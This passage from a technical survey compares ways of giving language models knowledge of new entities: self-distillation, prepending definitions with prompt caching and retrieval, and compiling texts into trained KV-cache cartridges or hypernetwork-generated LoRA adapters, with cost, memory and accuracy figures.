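Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) got the best result for distillation on real events in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They present their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, with reverse KL, but report that forward KL worked best in practice.

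GPT-5 wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, including the Myanmar earthquake and Hurricane Melissa. During training, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters answered each question with only the question in its prompt, while its teacher's prompt also contained the article and the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test questions. The lenient score accepts incomplete answers if they contain no errors. Indirect questions don't name the event, for example "Which countries required international humanitarian aid in 2025?"

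| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| Correct article prepended | 91 | 100 | 100 |

On these figures, distillation does almost as well as prepending the definition. Its lead over fine-tuning is largest on indirect questions, which come closest here to testing propagation.

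But the teacher was given more than the article. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave it only the article, the student's strict score dropped from 89% to 75%. That version is the closest to making a model act as if a text were in its prompt, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. The near tie therefore depends on a person or model first writing correct answers to many questions.

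The released data contain 1,129 training questions about a single storm, Cyclone Ditwah. With so many questions about one article, many test questions probably ask about facts that also came up in training. A developer with a one-sentence definition couldn't write a thousand distinct questions about it without inventing facts. None of these newer studies repeats the 2023 test, which used one sentence per entity and tested the model on Wikipedia text, so there are no newer figures directly comparable to the shares of 63% and 57%.

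Training became unstable in both Ye's and Shenfeld's experiments when the teacher used the student's latest weights. Ye and colleagues froze the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher limited the student's improvement, so they used a running average of the student's weights instead.

### When the teacher has little to correct

Shenfeld and colleagues showed that on-policy training beats training on the teacher's text for a tool-use task, but they didn't make that comparison for facts. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) makes it using the questions about Cyclone Ditwah and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on the teacher's answers reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens as on-policy training, but on-policy training ended with higher accuracy.

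It was slow because the teacher has to continue whatever the student has written. In one example, the student is asked about a fictional company's marketing team and begins "Marketing team is". The teacher would next name who leads the team. If the student instead starts a generic description of what marketing teams do, the teacher can only sensibly continue that description, and its information about the company hardly affects the next words. On the cyclone questions, the average loss per token fell from between 1.5 and 2.0 near the start of the student's answers to about 0.5 by the 75th token.

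In Talaei and colleagues' remedy, the student writes the text, but the teacher chooses the next token wherever their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. On the cyclone questions, this matched the accuracy of on-policy training with 38% fewer training tokens. On an invented company memo, it used 48% fewer tokens and scored 1.35 points lower. The teacher's prompt in these tests contained the question and its correct answer, so the results show how efficiently a student can absorb answers but provide little evidence about whether it can use a definition in new ways.

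### Side effects on other abilities

Advocates of on-policy training expect it to cause less forgetting because training on the student's own text changes its weights less. Talaei and colleagues found support for this when they taught chemistry to a 7-billion-parameter model. Its average on six general tests fell by 6.6 points after training on the teacher's text, 4.5 after on-policy training and 1.4 with their mixed method. However, chemistry questions mostly test a skill rather than knowledge of new entities.

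Training on facts about invented entities did far more damage in *MixSD* (2026). On-policy self-distillation taught three Qwen3 models 99–100% of the facts, so a student can still memorise facts when it trains on its own text. But the smallest model's average on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 56.5% to 5.1%, which was worse than the 14.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The 4-billion-parameter model's average fell from 82.6% to 60.6%, which was better than the 43.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

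*MixSD* instead builds each training answer token by token, randomly choosing whether a model with access to the fact or one without it supplies the next token. Ordinary training on these answers kept the 4-billion-parameter model's average at 77.5% when the two sources were equally likely, but its recall of the facts dropped to 89%. The 8-billion-parameter model kept its full average and recalled 97%. The recall scores cover only the facts used in training, not inferences from them.

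Model size matters for the teacher as well. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues' method scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion, probably because larger models make better use of what is in their prompts. The method also took about four times as long as fine-tuning. Students sometimes copied their teachers' phrasing, opening an answer with "Based on the text..." when there was no text in the prompt. Leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss largely fixed this.

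## What does a definition in the prompt cost at each question?

A model has to process a prepended definition again whenever someone asks about the entity, but the definition's length doesn't depend on how many other entities there are. Onoe and colleagues wanted models that can learn about many new entities over time and ruled out prepending because of "poor scaling", although none of their prompts contained more than one definition.

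How well prepending scales depends on which definitions go into the prompt. A developer can put all N definitions before every question, but the prompt then grows with N even when the question concerns a single entity. Software can instead scan the question for known names and prepend only the matching definitions, or search a store for the k texts that seem most relevant. Both methods keep the prompt short however many definitions there are, but they fail when they find the wrong text or none.

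### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel (prefill), then writes the answer one token at a time (decoding). The KV cache holds the attention keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every decoding step.

A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition (Erdil, 2025, *Inference Economics of Language Models*). If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, P counts only those. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needs about 16 billion operations, or 16 GFLOPs, per token, so processing a 40-token definition takes about 640 GFLOPs.

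Attention adds 4 · L · h · d · ℓ operations for a token that attends to ℓ tokens, where L is the number of layers, h the number of attention heads and d the size of each head. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 32 heads of size 128, so attention adds roughly half a million operations for each token attended to. This is little after a single definition. After 1,000 definitions of 40 tokens each, ℓ is 40,000 and attention takes 21 GFLOPs per token, more than the weights do. Reading all 1,000 definitions takes about 1.1 million GFLOPs, about 1,650 times as many as reading one.

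Running times grow the same way. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) ran the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a laptop chip. Prefill took 0.67 seconds for 255 tokens and 14.7 seconds for 3,774, which is 22 times as long for 15 times as much text.

### Memory for 1,000 definitions

The KV cache takes up

bytes per token = 2 · L · h_kv · d · b,

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, h_kv is the number of key-value heads and b is the number of bytes per stored number. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128, and usually stores numbers in 2 bytes, so each token takes 2 · 80 · 8 · 128 · 2 = 327,680 bytes.

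The table applies the formula to 1,000 definitions of 40 tokens each. The per-token figures for Llama 2 follow from *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), those for Qwen3.6 come from *Minima-KV* (2026), and the rest come from *KV-LTM* (2026).

| Model | Bytes per token | Cache for 1,000 definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 819,200 | 32.8 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 327,680 | 13.1 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 5.2 GB |
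| DeepSeek-V3 | 70,272 | 2.8 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 2.6 GB |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,344 | 2.3 GB |

Model size poorly predicts how much cache a model needs per token. Llama 2 13B, from 2023, needs more than twelve times as much as Qwen3.6-27B, although it has half as many parameters. Newer models save memory by letting several attention heads share one key and value, or by storing a compressed vector instead. In Qwen3.6-27B, only 16 of the 64 layers keep a key and a value for every token, and the others keep a state of fixed size.

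A cache of 13.1 GB would fill about a sixth of an 80 GB data-centre GPU, which is tolerable for one user but not for every user. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) puts the total cache size at close to 1 TiB for a hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each on a model like Llama 70B. A single 40-token definition takes up 13 MB on the same model.

The context window also limits how many definitions can be prepended, and this limit was much tighter in 2023. GPT2-XL can read only 1,024 tokens, or about 25 definitions. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1.05 million tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which is enough for about 26,000 definitions.

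### Prompt caching

If many prompts begin with the same text, a server can keep the KV cache for that text and skip its prefill next time. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) calculated the savings for Llama 3.1 8B on 64 mathematics questions, assuming 128-token answers. They compared the question alone with a prompt that first gives eight worked examples. The examples add about 1,530 tokens, as many as 38 short definitions.

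| Prompt | Prompt tokens | GFLOPs per question | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69 | 3,180 | 25 MB |
| Examples, processed every time | 1,602 | 29,350 | 216 MB |
| Examples, cached | 1,602 | 3,340 | 216 MB |

Without caching, the examples made each question take about nine times as much computation. Caching removed more than 99% of the extra computation but did not reduce memory use. The remaining 160 GFLOPs come from the new tokens attending to the examples.

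Even with caching, definitions in the prompt also slow down generation, because the GPU has to read the weights and the whole cache from memory at each decoding step. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula for the time this takes in *SnowballCost*. For Qwen2.5-72B on four GPUs, the formula gives 31.4 milliseconds per token with a negligible prompt, and a 40,000-token prompt would add about 2.3 milliseconds, or 7%. The delay grows when a server handles several requests together, because it reads the weights once for all of them but normally reads each request's cache separately. Ten such requests would add about 23 milliseconds to every step, unless the serving software can read the shared definitions once for all of them.

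In Zhang's test, reusing a stored cache didn't make the answer worse, since the model wrote the same 24 tokens as it did from a fresh prefill. Storing the cache at lower precision halved its size, but only 16 of 32 tokens matched.

The main restriction is that the reused text must come first in the prompt and stay identical. Each token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it, so a change invalidates the cache from that point on. Putting the definitions before the question and adding new ones at the end of the list keeps the cached definitions reusable. Correcting definition 500 of 1,000 means processing the last 20,000 tokens again.

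This restriction makes caching less useful for retrieval, because different questions bring different texts into the prompt. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites one commercial retrieval service in which exact caching could serve only 8% of requests. A server can instead cache each text separately and join the caches when a question arrives, but then the model has processed each text without the others in context. In the paper's tests across five models, joined caches corrected only for position kept 63% of the documents' benefit on questions about scientific papers and 21% on questions that combine several articles. For definitions of 40 tokens, processing the text again is simpler and takes little compute.

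### What providers charge

Providers pass on part of the saving from caching. The prices below are in US dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Google. The last two columns give the cost of putting 1,000 definitions (40,000 tokens) before one question.

| Model | Input | Cached input | 1,000 definitions, uncached | 1,000 definitions, cached |
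|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 32¢ | 1.6¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 8¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 32¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 16¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | 8¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Gemini Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | 3¢ | 0.3¢ |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's uncached price, including one definition in the prompt costs about 0.03 cents per question. That is about the price of eight tokens of the answer, since output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Including all 1,000 definitions costs 32 cents per question, the same as including one definition in 1,000 questions.

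The first request costs more than the table shows. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for 30 minutes and 2.5 times to store it for 12 hours. Anthropic charges 1.25 times for five minutes and twice for an hour. Google bills storage by the hour, at $0.50 per million tokens until the end of 2026 and $1 after that. With the shortest option from OpenAI or Anthropic, caching saves money if a second question arrives before the stored prompt expires, but a service that gets one question a day saves nothing by caching.

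Discounts on cached text have grown quickly. In June 2026, Zhang described a tenfold discount as usual and argued that caching saved enough computation to allow a larger one. Cached text now costs a fortieth of the normal input price on Claude Fable 5.2.

At these prices, a small collection of definitions doesn't need retrieval. Five retrieved definitions take up 200 uncached tokens, which cost 0.16 cents on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The same amount pays for about 100 cached definitions on Astra and 200 on Fable, if there are enough questions to make the cost of storing them negligible. For smaller collections, prepending every definition is cheaper than retrieving five, and the right one is always in the prompt. With 10,000 definitions, even cached input costs 8 cents per question on Fable and 16 on Astra.

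Very long prompts can cost more per token. For GPT-6 Astra, the input and cache rates double once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, or about 6,800 definitions. For its recent models, Anthropic charges the normal rate for prompts of up to a million tokens.

### Finding the right definition

The simplest lookup is a table of names. If the question contains "Cravity", the software prepends the definition of Cravity.

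Retrieval can also find texts that don't share the question's wording. A smaller network usually turns each text into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A developer computes a vector for each definition in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes the question's vector, compares it with the stored ones and prepends the k closest definitions. The smaller network also has a knowledge cutoff, so a new name may add little useful information to the vector. Many systems therefore also score each text by how many words it shares with the question.

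This search takes more compute as definitions accumulate, but it starts from very little. Comparing two vectors of 1,000 numbers takes about 2,000 operations, so checking a question against a million definitions takes about 2 GFLOPs, an eighth of what Llama 3.1 8B uses to process one token. Approximate search methods need far fewer operations. OpenAI sells file search for $2.50 per 1,000 calls, with the first gigabyte of storage free. The text of a million short definitions takes up about 160 MB.

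"Poor scaling" is a fair objection to prepending every definition, but not to prepending only the one a question needs, as the 2023 experiments did. The computation per question then barely grows as entities accumulate. A larger store also contains more definitions that nearly fit a question, which is the more serious problem.

The 2023 results give a rough idea of how reliable a lookup has to be. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-Neo scored 34.1% with no definition, 60.0% with the right one and 27.7% with a random one. If the lookup succeeds a fraction r of the time and otherwise returns a random definition, the expected score is 60.0r + 27.7(1 − r). This exceeds the score with no definition once r passes 0.2, but r has to be about 0.93 to match the 57.7% from full fine-tuning. This comparison leaves out the damage fine-tuning did to answers about other entities. A real lookup error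 would probably return the definition of a similar entity instead of a random one, which could mislead the model more.

Retrieval also works better for some subjects than others. In the studies described earlier, it worked well for the events of 2024 but poorly for the obscure facts in WikiDYK, presumably because the right text was hard to find.

Looking up definitions by name can return the wrong one when a name is ambiguous. A question about when *Dracula* was published is about the novel, but a name match would prepend the definition of the television serial. The simplest remedy is to store a definition for each meaning and prepend them all. This adds about 40 tokens per extra meaning, and the model then has to select the relevant one. A capable model should do this easily if the question gives any hint.

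Some questions don't name the entity, such as the one from Shenfeld and colleagues about which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025. Their model did well on such questions when the researchers put the right article in its prompt. Without that help, a name table would find no match, and a similarity search would have to connect the question to several texts at once, including ones about an earthquake in Myanmar and a hurricane.

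Questions that chain facts need more than one search. For the earlier question about a drug that targets proteins expressed in embryos, a system has to find the protein before it can search for the drug. Questions about the whole collection, such as how many of this year's new phones can fold, may need every definition. Putting every definition in the prompt handles both kinds of question without any search, as long as the model can use such a long prompt.

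### What irrelevant text does to the answer

Attention gives each token in the prompt a weight proportional to the exponential of its score, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an attention head retrieves the genre of *Dracula*, and "horror" scores 8 points higher than every other token. With one 40-token definition in the prompt, "horror" gets about 99% of the attention, because its weight is e⁸, or about 2,981, times that of each of the other 39 tokens. With 40,000 tokens in the prompt, it gets 7%. To get the same share as before, it would have to score almost 15 points higher than the other tokens.

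Trained models can produce very large differences in score, so long prompts don't have to fail in this way. But the effect is real. Xiong and colleagues proved that adding text to a prompt changes a head's output from u′ to

u = w · u′ + b,

where b is what the head takes from the added text and w is the share of attention left for everything else. As they added more worked examples, w approached zero. The same formula holds when the added text is a list of definitions, most of which have nothing to do with the question.

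Two results from 2025 described earlier fit this pattern. Lampinen and colleagues saw interference in Gemini 1.5 Flash's longest prompts, and retrieved articles worsened Llama 3.1 8B's answers about facts it already knew. Neither result exactly matches the case of a long list of short definitions, because whole articles contain more distracting detail and Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations old.

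Onoe and colleagues tested irrelevant definitions, but only one at a time and in place of the right one. Even where the right definition would have contained the answer, a random one raised GPT-Neo's perplexity from 21.1 to 35.7. This shows what a failed lookup can do to a small model, but not how a current model copes with one right definition among 999 others. Developers who plan to prepend every definition would need to measure accuracy on their own questions as the list grows.

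A system can avoid some of this harm by prepending nothing when no definition fits the question well. A stricter threshold for fit keeps out more distracting definitions but also omits more useful ones. The threshold matters most for services where few questions involve a new entity, because wrong definitions would then mostly affect questions the model could have answered without help.

### Web search in current assistants

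All the methods so far need a definition prepared in advance. For entities without one, assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use web search, which is still a form of prepending but takes its text from the open web. The developer gives the model a search tool, and the model decides when to use it and writes the query. The provider runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model can then answer or search again.

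Web search works fairly well for new vocabulary. In the Korean study by Kim and colleagues, it greatly improved definitions of words coined after the models' cutoffs. But at least 30% of the definitions were still not correct, even though the question contained little besides the unfamiliar word.

Questions about familiar-looking names are riskier than questions about unknown ones like "Cravity", which give the model a reason to search. For a question about *Dracula*, or about who runs a well-known company, the weights already contain a plausible answer, so the model has to recognise that its knowledge is out of date before it searches. Developers can reduce this risk by stating today's date in the prompt and telling the model when to search, though the model will then make some unnecessary searches.

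OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the normal input price for the text the search returns. Google gives developers 5,000 free searches a month and then charges $14 per 1,000. According to Anthropic, an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which would cost 2 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. One search that returns one page therefore costs about 3 cents, nearly a hundred times the price of a prepared 40-token definition.

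Search results also stay in the conversation, and Anthropic bills them as input again on every later turn. Over ten more turns, that one page would add 20 cents at the uncached price, or half a cent if the cache stays active throughout. A service that often gets questions about the same new entity can avoid most of this cost by storing a one-sentence definition after the first search, but someone has to update the definition when the facts change.

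## Can a definition be compiled once into an adapter or a cache?

Several recent methods process a text once and save the result as a shortened KV cache or a LoRA adapter, which a server loads when a question needs it. The model's weights don't change, so unloading the cache or adapter undoes the update completely. Researchers developed these methods for long documents, and most of the savings depend on the documents being long.

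### A trained KV cache

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich et al., 2025) replaces a text's ordinary KV cache with a much shorter one, called a cartridge. For a text of more than 100,000 tokens, the cartridge might take up only as much memory as the cache for 2,048 tokens. Training adjusts the cartridge's keys and values directly, so they don't have to correspond to real words, and the model stays frozen. When a question arrives, the server loads the cartridge in place of the text's own cache.

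The simplest way to train a cartridge is with next-token prediction on the text. A model using a cartridge trained this way could recite the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it answered other questions about the text poorly. Models fine-tuned on a bare definition have much the same problem.

Eyuboglu and colleagues got much better results from synthetic conversations. They give the model a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens and a general instruction, such as to write a question or a request for a summary. The model writes a message about the chunk, then answers it with the chunk still in its prompt. Context distillation then trains the model with the cartridge to match the probabilities of the model with the chunk. On translation from Kalamang, a language with little written material, context distillation scored 33.5 on a measure of character overlap, compared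 with 24.9 for next-token training on the same conversations.

Across the tests, these cartridges matched the quality of having the full text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory. The server's peak output was 26.4 times higher, because smaller caches let it handle more users at once. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times on medical records to 100 times on research papers. Training a cartridge this good for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, so it makes sense only for a text that many questions refer to.

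The same researchers also trained LoRA adapters. On the Kalamang test, a cartridge of about 0.6 GB scored 4.5 points higher than an adapter of the same size. Increasing the adapter's size from 0.15 to 1.06 GB lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 54.7% to 45.3%, while increasing the cartridge's size from 0.15 to 0.96 GB lowered it only to 54.3%. This is probably because an adapter changes the computation for every token, whereas a cartridge unrelated to the question can receive little attention. An adapter for a single definition would be far smaller than these, so it might reduce accuracy less.

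Diaz (2025) found in *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* that training barely changes a cartridge's keys but changes its values a lot. Training therefore seems to preserve how attention is routed and change the content it retrieves. When Diaz replaced the keys of cartridges for medical records with keys from cartridges for unrelated texts, accuracy fell from 38% to 34% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 35.5% to 28.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. If training can't easily create good keys, a cartridge's accuracy should depend on its starting point. It did in Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on medical records, where cartridges that started from random numbers reached 29.9% and those that started from the cache of the text's first p tokens reached 55.3%.

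### Loading several cartridges together

Questions about more than one entity may need several cartridges. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained separate cartridges on the annual reports of four companies, including AMD and Pepsi, then loaded them in pairs for questions that needed both reports. The pairs predicted the reference answers better than a single cartridge did, and better than a prompt with the reports cut to fit.

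This didn't carry over to larger numbers. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) trained one cartridge for each of 20 fictional patients and asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 400 multiple-choice questions about the patients' records. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Only the right cartridge loaded | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each cartridge separately | 73.6 | 26.0 |
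| Together, 10 active | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| Together, 20 active | 79.0 | 77.8 |

With 20 separately trained cartridges loaded, the model scored lower than the 37.5% it got with no records. With the right patient's full record in the prompt, it scored 87.4%.

In joint training, a quarter of the examples include other patients' cartridges alongside the relevant one, so the model's attention has to find the right one. This works well for a fixed collection but is awkward for entities that arrive one at a time, because the older cartridges would not have been trained alongside the new one. Hardalov and colleagues trained each collection as a whole and didn't report tests of adding cartridges later.

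A single cartridge for the whole collection did worse than separate cartridges. For the medical records, one cartridge of 28,672 tokens scored 72.6%, while separate ones totalling about 23,600 tokens scored 80.1% with the right one loaded. The gap was much wider for 380 extracts from company financial reports, where a single cartridge of the same size scored 13.0% and separate ones totalling about 26,000 tokens scored 45.0%.

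Texts full of specific facts were also harder to compress. With cartridges a hundredth as long as the documents, the model answered questions about IT support notes as well as it did with the full text. On the financial reports, however, accuracy fell from 66.8% with the full text to 62.7% with cartridges half as long and 23.0% with cartridges a hundredth as long. A good definition is nearly all specific facts, so it probably wouldn't compress well.

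Some errors came from attaching a fact to the wrong entity. In one example, the model had to compare the shareholder return of the delivery company UPS with that of a transport index. It recalled the UPS figure correctly but used the S&P 500's figure instead of the transport index's.

### Generating an adapter in one pass

Cartridges need a training run for each text. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a hypernetwork that converts a text into a LoRA adapter. The hypernetwork's input is the internal states of the frozen model as it processes the text, whereas the hypernetworks in MEND and PropMEND take a fine-tuning gradient.

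In each layer, eight learned queries attend to the states of all the text's tokens and produce eight vectors. The hypernetwork turns each vector into one row of the adapter's matrix A and one column of B. The resulting rank-8 adapter is the same size whatever the text's length, unless the text is very long. The hypernetwork processes very long texts in chunks of up to about 8,000 tokens, and each chunk contributes eight ranks to the adapter.

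Training minimises

KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ + H_φ(c)}(y | x) ),

averaged over many texts c, questions x and answers y that the model wrote with the text in its prompt. H_φ(c) is the adapter that the hypernetwork generates for c. This is the usual loss for context distillation, but training changes the hypernetwork's weights φ instead of producing a separate student for each text. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it used about 3.2 million texts and took around five days on eight H200 GPUs. After that, generating an adapter for a new text takes less than a second.

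On SQuAD, a test of questions about short Wikipedia passages, Doc-to-LoRA's adapters reached 82.5% of the score the model got with the passage in its prompt. Ordinary context distillation was slower and less accurate. On 100 of the questions, distilling each passage with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65%, compared with 86.6% for Doc-to-LoRA. Distilling with the test question itself reached 98.8%, so a rank-8 adapter can store the answer, but it is hard to train one without knowing the question in advance.

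Doc-to-LoRA's most striking memory saving comes from a separate, artificial test in which the answer was always a four-digit number hidden in filler text. Charakorn and colleagues trained a hypernetwork specifically for this test. With 128,000 tokens of text, answering from the prompt took over 12 GB of extra memory, compared with under 50 MB with an adapter, but the hypernetwork's accuracy was close to perfect only up to about 40,000 tokens. On real documents of up to 32,000 tokens, the prompt took around 1 GB and the adapter under 100 MB.

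On long documents, the adapters reached about 85% of the full-text score on one set of questions that combine facts, but only 48% on a set of mixed documents and 54% on research papers. With Mistral 7B as the base model, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor ordinary distillation did noticeably better on long documents than the model did with no document.

The adapters could also interfere with unrelated questions. The Gemma model scored 0.201 on SQuAD questions when its prompt contained only "You are a useful assistant" in place of the passage. With an adapter generated from that sentence, it scored 0.096. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned to treat every question as being about the text, because all its training questions were. Adding unrelated questions to the training data might fix this.

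### Facts about fictional entities

In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce CLIK, a hypernetwork with about one billion parameters. It generates the adapter for all layers together, so the weights in one layer can depend on those in others. They compared it with a version of Doc-to-LoRA that they retrained on the same data for the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

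The first two columns below give the percentage of correct answers to questions about invented people, organisations and places, and about texts that contradict well-known facts. The other two give F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts.

| Source of the information | Fictional entities | Contradicted facts | SQuAD | HotpotQA |
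|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 0.0 | 15.1 | 20.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 44.9 | 37.9 | 29.6 | 15.3 |
| CLIK adapter | 67.4 | 56.1 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Text in the prompt | 91.4 | 84.7 | 71.1 | 65.2 |

Of the tests in these studies, the one on fictional entities comes closest to teaching a new entity from a definition. On that test, CLIK's adapters provided 73% of the improvement that came from having the text in the prompt, compared with only 18% on HotpotQA. Adapters generated in one pass therefore also seem to be much better for looking up a fact than for combining it with others.

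Doc-to-LoRA's SQuAD score is much lower here than in its original test, partly because its answers were longer. The retrained version's answers contained 79% of the reference words, compared with 90% when the passage was in the prompt, but they also contained many extra words, which F1 penalises. Charakorn and colleagues had trained their version on many questions that asked for only the answer, and Zhong and colleagues hadn't.

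Interference was also lower in these tests. On general-knowledge questions that the base model had answered correctly, accuracy was 96.4% with an unrelated CLIK adapter and 97.8% with unrelated text in the prompt.

### Reproducing a document on a much larger model

The models discussed so far are small. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) generated adapters for a much larger one, the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek v4 Flash. They did most of the training on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, then moved the hypernetwork to the large model.

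They measured how well the model could reproduce a document it had never seen, given the adapter and the instruction "Reproduce the document." For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model's most probable next token was correct 84.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the original model reading the same document. This is a large gain in recall, but the test is easier than writing out the document from memory, because the model was always given the true text up to that point and one mistake didn't lead to others. On the shortest documents, which had 256 tokens, accuracy was at best 93%. If errors were independent, a model with 93% accuracy would reproduce a 40-token definition without a mistake only about 5% of the time.

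The gain nearly disappeared at 8,192 tokens, twice the longest training length. At 16,384 tokens, accuracy with the adapter fell to 22–25%, far below the original model's.

Devine and colleagues show that one forward pass can put a lot of text into the weights of a large model. They didn't test question answering, which they plan to train for next, so their results don't show whether the model can use the text. The cartridges that only let a model recite text are a reason for caution.

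### Storage for one-sentence definitions

Zhong and colleagues give the size of a CLIK adapter as 40.5 MiB, or 42.5 MB, which is as much as the KV cache for 288 tokens of text on the same model. They also tested a smaller version, CLIK-B, which generates only one matrix per layer and shares the rest of the adapter across all texts. The smallest cartridge in Hardalov and colleagues' system takes up as much memory as 16 tokens. At 147,456 bytes per token and 40 tokens per definition, one object per entity would require:

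| Stored for each entity | Size | 1,000 entities | 1 million entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition as text | 160 bytes | 160 KB | 160 MB |
| Smallest cartridge | 2.4 MB | 2.4 GB | 2.4 TB |
| CLIK-B adapter | 2.9 MB | 2.9 GB | 2.9 TB |
| Ordinary KV cache of the definition | 5.9 MB | 5.9 GB | 5.9 TB |
| CLIK adapter | 42.5 MB | 42.5 GB | 42.5 TB |

A CLIK adapter is therefore about seven times as large as the cache it replaces and over 250,000 times as large as the text. CLIK-B and the smallest cartridge use about half the memory of the ordinary cache, but they are less well tested for this purpose. Zhong and colleagues left CLIK-B out of the test on fictional entities and report that its accuracy drops substantially outside question answering. Nobody in these studies trained a cartridge on a single sentence.

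An adapter wouldn't save much time either. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the model took 182 milliseconds to read a 2,048-token text, or less than 4 milliseconds per 40 tokens. Generating a CLIK adapter for the long text took 427 milliseconds, and loading a stored one took 0.9. For later questions about the same text, the model began its answer after 3.5 milliseconds with the adapter and 3.7 with an ordinary prompt cache. The adapters' main advantage was that they used less memory. With 32 simultaneous requests about different long texts, the server produced 8,300 tokens per second with adapters and 5,200 with full caches. The cache for a 40-token definition is already tiny, so an adapter would save almost no memory.

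A CLIK adapter stays the same size for longer texts, so it takes less memory than an ordinary cache once it holds about eight definitions. Fifty definitions would fit within the 2,048 tokens that CLIK's training allowed for, and their ordinary cache would be about seven times as large as the adapter. But these studies didn't test lists of unrelated definitions, and the poor results for a single cartridge of financial reports suggest that the facts would interfere with one another. The developer would also have to regenerate the whole adapter to correct one definition.

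### Choosing and combining objects

A system with one adapter or cache per entity still has to find the right one, so it needs the same table of names or similarity search as a store of definitions. Hardalov and colleagues searched the original texts and loaded the cartridges for the best matches. On the medical records, this scored 75.4%, equal to ordinary retrieval's best, with 2,673 tokens instead of 9,860. Ordinary retrieval did slightly better on the IT support notes, 73.2% to 71.0%.

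When the loaded cartridges didn't include the right patient's, accuracy was 27–31%, lower than the 37.5% with no records at all. Loading more cartridges makes this less likely but can add confusion. On the financial reports, accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.7% when the system used the ten best matches instead of five. Cartridges also have to come at the start of the prompt, so loading one mid-conversation means reprocessing the conversation.

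Adapters combine differently. Doc-to-LoRA and Internalizer stack the matrices they generate for separate chunks, which is the same as adding the updates:

[B₁ B₂] [A₁; A₂] = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂.

When two adapters are joined, both updates apply to every token, with no attention step to select the relevant one. Internalizer's adapters worked well with up to eight chunks of a single document, the range used in training, but gave almost no benefit with 16. These studies didn't join adapters for separate entities, which may interfere more because they weren't trained to work together.

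Updating an existing adapter is also difficult. Zhong and colleagues tried to add new information by giving CLIK its previous adapter and only the new text, without extra training. The SQuAD score fell from 46.3 to 25.2. Generating a new adapter from the old and new text together avoided the drop, but that requires keeping the original text.

To answer a question that compares two new entities, a developer could load two adapters that have never been used together, or generate a new one from both definitions. Putting both definitions in the prompt instead takes about 80 tokens.

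## What happens to earlier entities when new ones keep arriving?

A researcher can teach a model N new entities in three ways. Independent updates give every entity its own fresh copy of the model. A joint batch covers all the entities in one training run. In a sequence, each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced. If U is the update method, θ₀ the original weights and dᵢ the definition of entity i, the resulting weights are:

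- independent updates: θᵢ = U(θ₀, dᵢ)
- joint batch: θ = U(θ₀, {d₁, …, d_N})
- sequence: θᵢ = U(θᵢ₋₁, dᵢ)

News arrives as a sequence, but most of the results so far come from independent updates or joint batches.

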